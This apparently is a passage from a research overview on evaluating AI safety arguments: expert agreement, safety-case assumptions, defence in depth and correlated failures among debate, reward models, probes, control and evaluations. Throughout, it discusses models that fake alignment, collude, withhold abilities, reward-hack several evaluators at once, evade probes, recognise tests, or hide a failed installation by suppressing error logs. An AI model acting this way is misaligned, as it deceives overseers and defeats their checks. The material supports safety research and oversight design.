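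With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so its overall score implies that it was usually wrong on the other 18. On pairs that answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5's weakness may therefore be partly a correctable habit and not a general lack of judgement.

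The human figure of 77% is more informative about arguable conditions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference became the label, which agreed 77% of the time with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion.

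The 77% figure measures agreement between researchers, and only on pairs where someone saw a clear difference. Agreement was 53% before discussion and filtering, barely better than chance, and 49% after discussion across all confidence levels. Only the judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion showed clear agreement, at 68%, and they made up less than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then reached 77% by requiring a two-point difference in scores and limiting how often one proposal could appear. A more usual measure, which needs a second researcher who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

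We can ask how accurate the experts would have to be to agree this often. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, and that two experts each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% gives p ≈ 87%, and the original 53% gives p ≈ 62%. But the equation has a second solution. Experts who were right only 13% of the time, because the same misconception usually misled them, would also agree on 77% of pairs. People generally assume the first solution, but justifying it requires evidence other than agreement, such as the experts' record on questions that were later settled.

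In an AI-assisted classification of the recorded discussions, 32% of the researchers' disagreements came from misreading a proposal, unclear text or not knowing about earlier work. More time and care should resolve most of those. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease. That should matter less for a condition, which is true or false regardless of what anyone values. A further 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. Experts are likely to disagree about a condition for the same reason, and more careful reading would not help.

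A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up gave researchers enough resources to form a considered opinion. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and some proposals were outside their specialities. Experts who spend months on one safety case should do better. The study is still a reason not to rely on one confident expert's quick opinion, because in most of these judgements a second expert was about as likely to disagree as to agree.

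### Labelling what an argument assumes

If expert opinion is this uneven, a decision-maker needs to know which parts of a safety argument depend on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, proposes that safety cases identify the kinds of assumption they make. Two of its categories are easy to confuse.

A *felicitous falsehood* is a deliberately false simplification used to make something easier to understand. The safety case must show that it is "true enough" for the decision. For example, a developer might treat test prompts as independent when they are clustered. If accounting for clustering raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.19%, the simplification is true enough for a developer who needs a rate below 1%, but not for one who needs a rate below 0.15%.

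A *useful assumption* is a statement that people accept so that they can reason further, whether or not it is true. For example, people who design control protocols assume that the model is working against its developers. Their argument for safety still stands if the model is in fact well behaved. Other assumptions are useful only for constructing an argument. Theorists may be able to prove a theorem about debate by assuming a limit on judges' errors, but developers cannot rely on the conclusion unless the limit holds.

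Either kind can also be open to defeat, meaning that someone has an unanswered reason to doubt it. A label that records this shows the decision-maker what to question. Under the proposal, the decision-maker asks two questions about each item: do I understand this, and does my decision depend on it? Not knowing how a test works may be harmless if only the result matters. If the decision depends on something the decision-maker doesn't understand, they must learn more, explain why it is reasonable to trust someone who does understand it, or decline to decide.

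The authors tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. They began with Google DeepMind's published argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and found that the company could not rely on it because it covered only use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. The argument also addressed only severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. An argument that satisfied the developer's experts would therefore not have covered most of the losses this customer wanted to prevent.

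The team eventually changed the decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to invest in better safeguards and gather more evidence. Comparing the case with guidance on human insiders also showed that nobody had considered whether the agent might influence employees or help a malicious outsider gain access. These results are useful, but the people who developed the method also ran the trial, and they did not try out the tests they had designed for decision-makers. Assumptions also can't be labelled unless someone recognises them. The proposal warns that a safety case may look coherent only because its authors left out awkward facts or dissenting experts.

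Experts from different fields may not agree on what a good argument looks like. Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering, object that AI developers often call a system safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and flight tests are only one part of the case for its safety. They also criticise a proposal to review "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases, because the UK Ministry of Defence had already rejected risk cases.

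A careful development process is weaker evidence of how a neural network will behave than of how an aircraft will, because engineers choose an aircraft's parts but nobody chooses a network's weights one by one. Feakins and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask for evidence from every stage of development, since decisions about training data and methods affect conditions that a final test cannot check. A developer who consulted only alignment researchers might never hear this objection to relying on a final test.

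### Confidence before training

Some theorists want experts to settle more of these questions before anyone trains a dangerous system. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, argues that the experiments under way at AI companies are unlikely to provide this kind of confidence. A method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and without a principled account of why it works, nobody can predict when that will happen. One of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate and co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues.

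Resolution seeks two kinds of reason for confidence. One is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which might allow researchers to rule out some outcomes based on the training data and method. The other is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and training time. Such a proof does not by itself establish how much data and training time are enough.

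Theorists have proved guarantees of this kind for some simple learning algorithms. They have not proved them for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to. It plans to make assumptions about training, prove what follows from them, and then make real training match them as closely as possible. It says that these assumptions may not strictly hold. It also describes its projects as bets that could all fail, and counts evidence that alignment is difficult as a worthwhile result.

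The organisation intends to automate much of this work. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that theory offers more sources of ground truth than trying to improve a score on an empirical test. An agent's proof can be checked without relying on a reviewer's taste, which partly addresses the worry about AI-written research. But people still have to choose the definitions and decide whether the premises describe a real system, and Sequent concedes that mistakes in work guided by research taste can be very hard to catch. It therefore also plans to test its theories by experiment, since even a formal proof about a simplified model leaves room for doubt.

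A theorem with false premises can still be informative if small errors in them weaken its conclusion only a little. Lang and colleagues' result about raters' beliefs has this property, so it would help if a cognitive scientist could argue that its assumptions about those beliefs are nearly right. The main theorem about prover-estimator debate allows much less error, since its conditions may have to hold on all but a few questions in a million. No expert could plausibly judge by argument alone whether a condition fails that rarely or ten times as often.

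## Whether the conditions fail together

A condition that nobody can check is less worrying if another technique would catch the problem when the condition fails. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes such a plan for AI systems at about the level of human experts. Developers would build "many largely-independent lines of defense", such as red-teaming, analysis of the network and monitoring after release. Whenever one of these revealed signs of misalignment in the model, developers would look for the cause and retrain it. Anthropic considers no single method reliable enough, but expects about half a dozen to be enough together. Safety engineers call this approach *defence in depth*. It adds the condition that the protections do not all fail for the same reason.

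### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first misses, so 1% of problems get past both.

Now suppose that 8% of problems have some feature that defeats both checks, such as a type of harm that neither was designed to look for. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must also miss about 2.2% of the remaining problems. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

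0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8%

Each check looks as good as before when tested alone, but the second now catches only a fifth of what the first misses. A third check with the same weakness would hardly help, just as an eleventh paper adds little if it relies on the same doubtful theory as the first ten.

Smaller overlaps matter too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the joint rate:

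joint misses = p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and c is the correlation between the misses. When both rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × c. The example above has a correlation of about 0.78, but even a correlation of 0.3 would raise the joint rate from 1% to 3.7%.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, October 2025) examines which alignment techniques might fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai call a circumstance a *failure mode* of a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance that the technique fails to provide safety. They chose seven failure modes that could affect many different techniques, drawing on the literature and their own critical analysis of the techniques.

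They applied the list to seven techniques. Learning from human feedback is the usual form of reward modelling, and learning from AI feedback replaces the raters with a model. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels the data for a stronger model. In iterated amplification, a person splits tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, and developers train a new system on the results. Representation engineering finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and uses them to change its behaviour. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. The seventh technique is debate.

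| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
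| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these methods carries a high risk. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which may be too expensive for competing companies. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. For example, if an existing check misses 10%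 of problems, adding an independent check that misses 30% leaves 3% undetected, while adding the check that shares a cause of failure with the existing one leaves 8%.

The paper's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because the two have almost no failure modes in common. Its discussion describes representation engineering as free of all of debate's other weaknesses, but its analysis counts dangerous generalisation against both. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which may be prone to deception and collusion according to the text but not according to the table.

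Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and give no probabilities, so it cannot show how often techniques would fail together. Suppose a failure mode arises 10% of the time and, when it does, each of two techniques has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other. Each fails 5% of the time, and both fail 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the rate for fully independent techniques, but half the rate for techniques that always fail together.

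The analysis covers debate and reward modelling. It covers probing only indirectly, through representation engineering, which also reads activations but then changes the model. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out control protocols and evaluations, which they consider promising additions to a layered defence because they work so differently.

### Three dependencies that recur

Three dependencies recur across the conditions of debate, reward modelling, probing, control and evaluations, though to different degrees in different techniques.

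| Technique | Correct human labels | Training that the model does not steer | Test cases that resemble use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges must be right about the claims they see | Debaters must try the winning arguments | Needed less if training continues during use |
| Reward modelling | Raters' choices must reflect what they want | The model must try the outputs that deserve reward | Scores must stay accurate for the outputs that training produces |
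| Probing | Labels must say correctly which statements are lies | Not needed to fit the probe, but the model must not have learned to evade it | Real lies must look like the test lies inside the network |
| Control | Testers must recognise harmful outcomes | Needed only for AI systems that the protocol trusts | The red team must be at least as capable as the model |
| Evaluations | Graders must recognise failures | Needed when testers use training to bring out an ability | Tasks must match use, and the model must not treat tests differently |

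One human mistake can therefore defeat several techniques. Take the agent that hides a failed installation by suppressing the error messages, and suppose everyone involved believes a clean log means success. Raters then reward the agent, debate judges accept the log as proof, graders pass the agent's work, and people labelling data for a probe mark the agent's false report as honest. A control protocol that relied on people reviewing logs would also miss the problem. A restriction on which systems the agent can reach would still work, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the log.

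A model that steers its own training could also defeat several techniques. If it can withhold a strong argument in debate, it may be able to withhold good answers in reward modelling and keep abilities hidden when testers use training to reveal them. Probes and access restrictions are less vulnerable to this, but developers can weaken any check by using it repeatedly. Anthropic warns that each round of finding a problem, retraining and testing again slightly favours models that evade the checks. With many excellent checks, developers might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three, a handful of rounds could cause a failure.

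Test cases create a less obvious link, because researchers rely on model organisms to test probes, elicitation methods and defences against exploration hacking. If planted flaws are easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training, the results for all three will be too optimistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI auditor that searched for biases planted in medical models. When the auditor could see only the models' outputs, its success closely followed how often each model mentioned its bias (a rank correlation of 0.79). A model with a natural flaw might mention it less, which could make the flaw harder to find.

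The techniques differ most in what they assume about the model's intentions. Control is meant to work even if the model is hostile. Debate requires the debaters to compete rather than collude, but not to be honest at the start. A probe doesn't require the model's cooperation, provided the model hasn't learned to disguise its activations. Behavioral tests require the model to behave as it would unobserved, and capability tests require it to try. Anthropic distinguishes its plan from control because the plan depends on existing methods being able to align early systems adequately.

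A reward model and an evaluation that rely on the same people's judgement are more likely to fail together than a probe and a restriction on access. But a model far more capable than its overseers could defeat all five techniques. It might mislead judges and raters, recognise tests, outdo the red team and learn to evade probes. Anthropic limits its plan to early systems for similar reasons.

### How often checks make the same mistakes

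Most experiments on shared errors compare AI models doing the same job. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The correction for clustered test prompts also works for judges, and it reduces the panel to

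9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

Knowing how often each pair of checks fails together is not enough to work out how often all of them do. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of problems, and each pair jointly misses 1%, as independence predicts. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to 1%, while full independence would make it 0.1%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

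Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models true and false statements and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also reports that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

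Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether reading activations makes errors more independent than reading answers. They adjusted the two methods to accept statements equally often. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false statements when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by probes. The formula shows where the improvement came from:

| | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | Total |
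|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate. But this experiment paired answers only with other answers and probes only with other probes, so it does not show how often a probe and a text check miss the same lie.

Some evidence suggests that those two checks can fail differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. With the reasoning removed, a reader could not tell the two apart from their transcripts, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. The researchers also cite mixed results from earlier comparisons, including one in which tools that read activations did not improve an AI auditor's performance.

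Correlated checks can still be worth having. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had received. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one.

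### When training or an adversary looks for the overlap

These error rates come from fixed sets of questions. Training against several checks at once is a harder test, because it rewards any output that wrongly passes all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined verdicts of several AI evaluators. Late in training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on school mathematics fell, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model seems to have found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

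Reward models have the same problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models worked better if their members were pre-trained separately, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, adding more of them makes training converge on behaviour that the bias favours.

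A hostile model could look for such overlaps on purpose, so miss rates measured on ordinary mistakes are weak evidence of how well the checks would catch deliberate attacks. A reader of an article by Foom about Dung and Mai's paper objected on these grounds that studying whether failures are correlated misses the point when the adversary is intelligent. That objection is too strong, because an adversary still has to get past each check, and checks with different weaknesses make that harder.

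*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) concludes that one very secure layer may be better than many weak ones, although weak layers can still delay an attacker or raise an alarm. A commenter replied that safety engineers use several barriers because even good ones fail, not to excuse weak ones. OscarD answered that limited resources force a choice between more layers and stronger ones. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) is more hopeful about using many defences, because an AI system would not know exactly which ones it faced. That advantage shrinks if developers publish their methods and later models train on the descriptions.

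### Testing for independence

Developers could measure overlap directly by planting problems, running every check on each one and counting the problems that all of them miss. Out of 100 planted problems, two independent checks that each miss 10% would both miss about one, while the checks with the common cause would both miss about eight. None of the experiments above did this for debate, probing, control and evaluations together. Anthropic suggests a tougher version, in which a red team that knows all the checks tries to build a misaligned model that passes them. A red team's failure would be only indirect evidence of safety. Researchers can only plant problems that they know how to recognise, so neither test covers mistakes that everyone shares.

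Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking two models about a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, but contradictions could prove this for only 2% to 11%. The rest were mostly cases where at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one. When both models do this, their answers look exactly like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these two cases without further assumptions about which statements are true.
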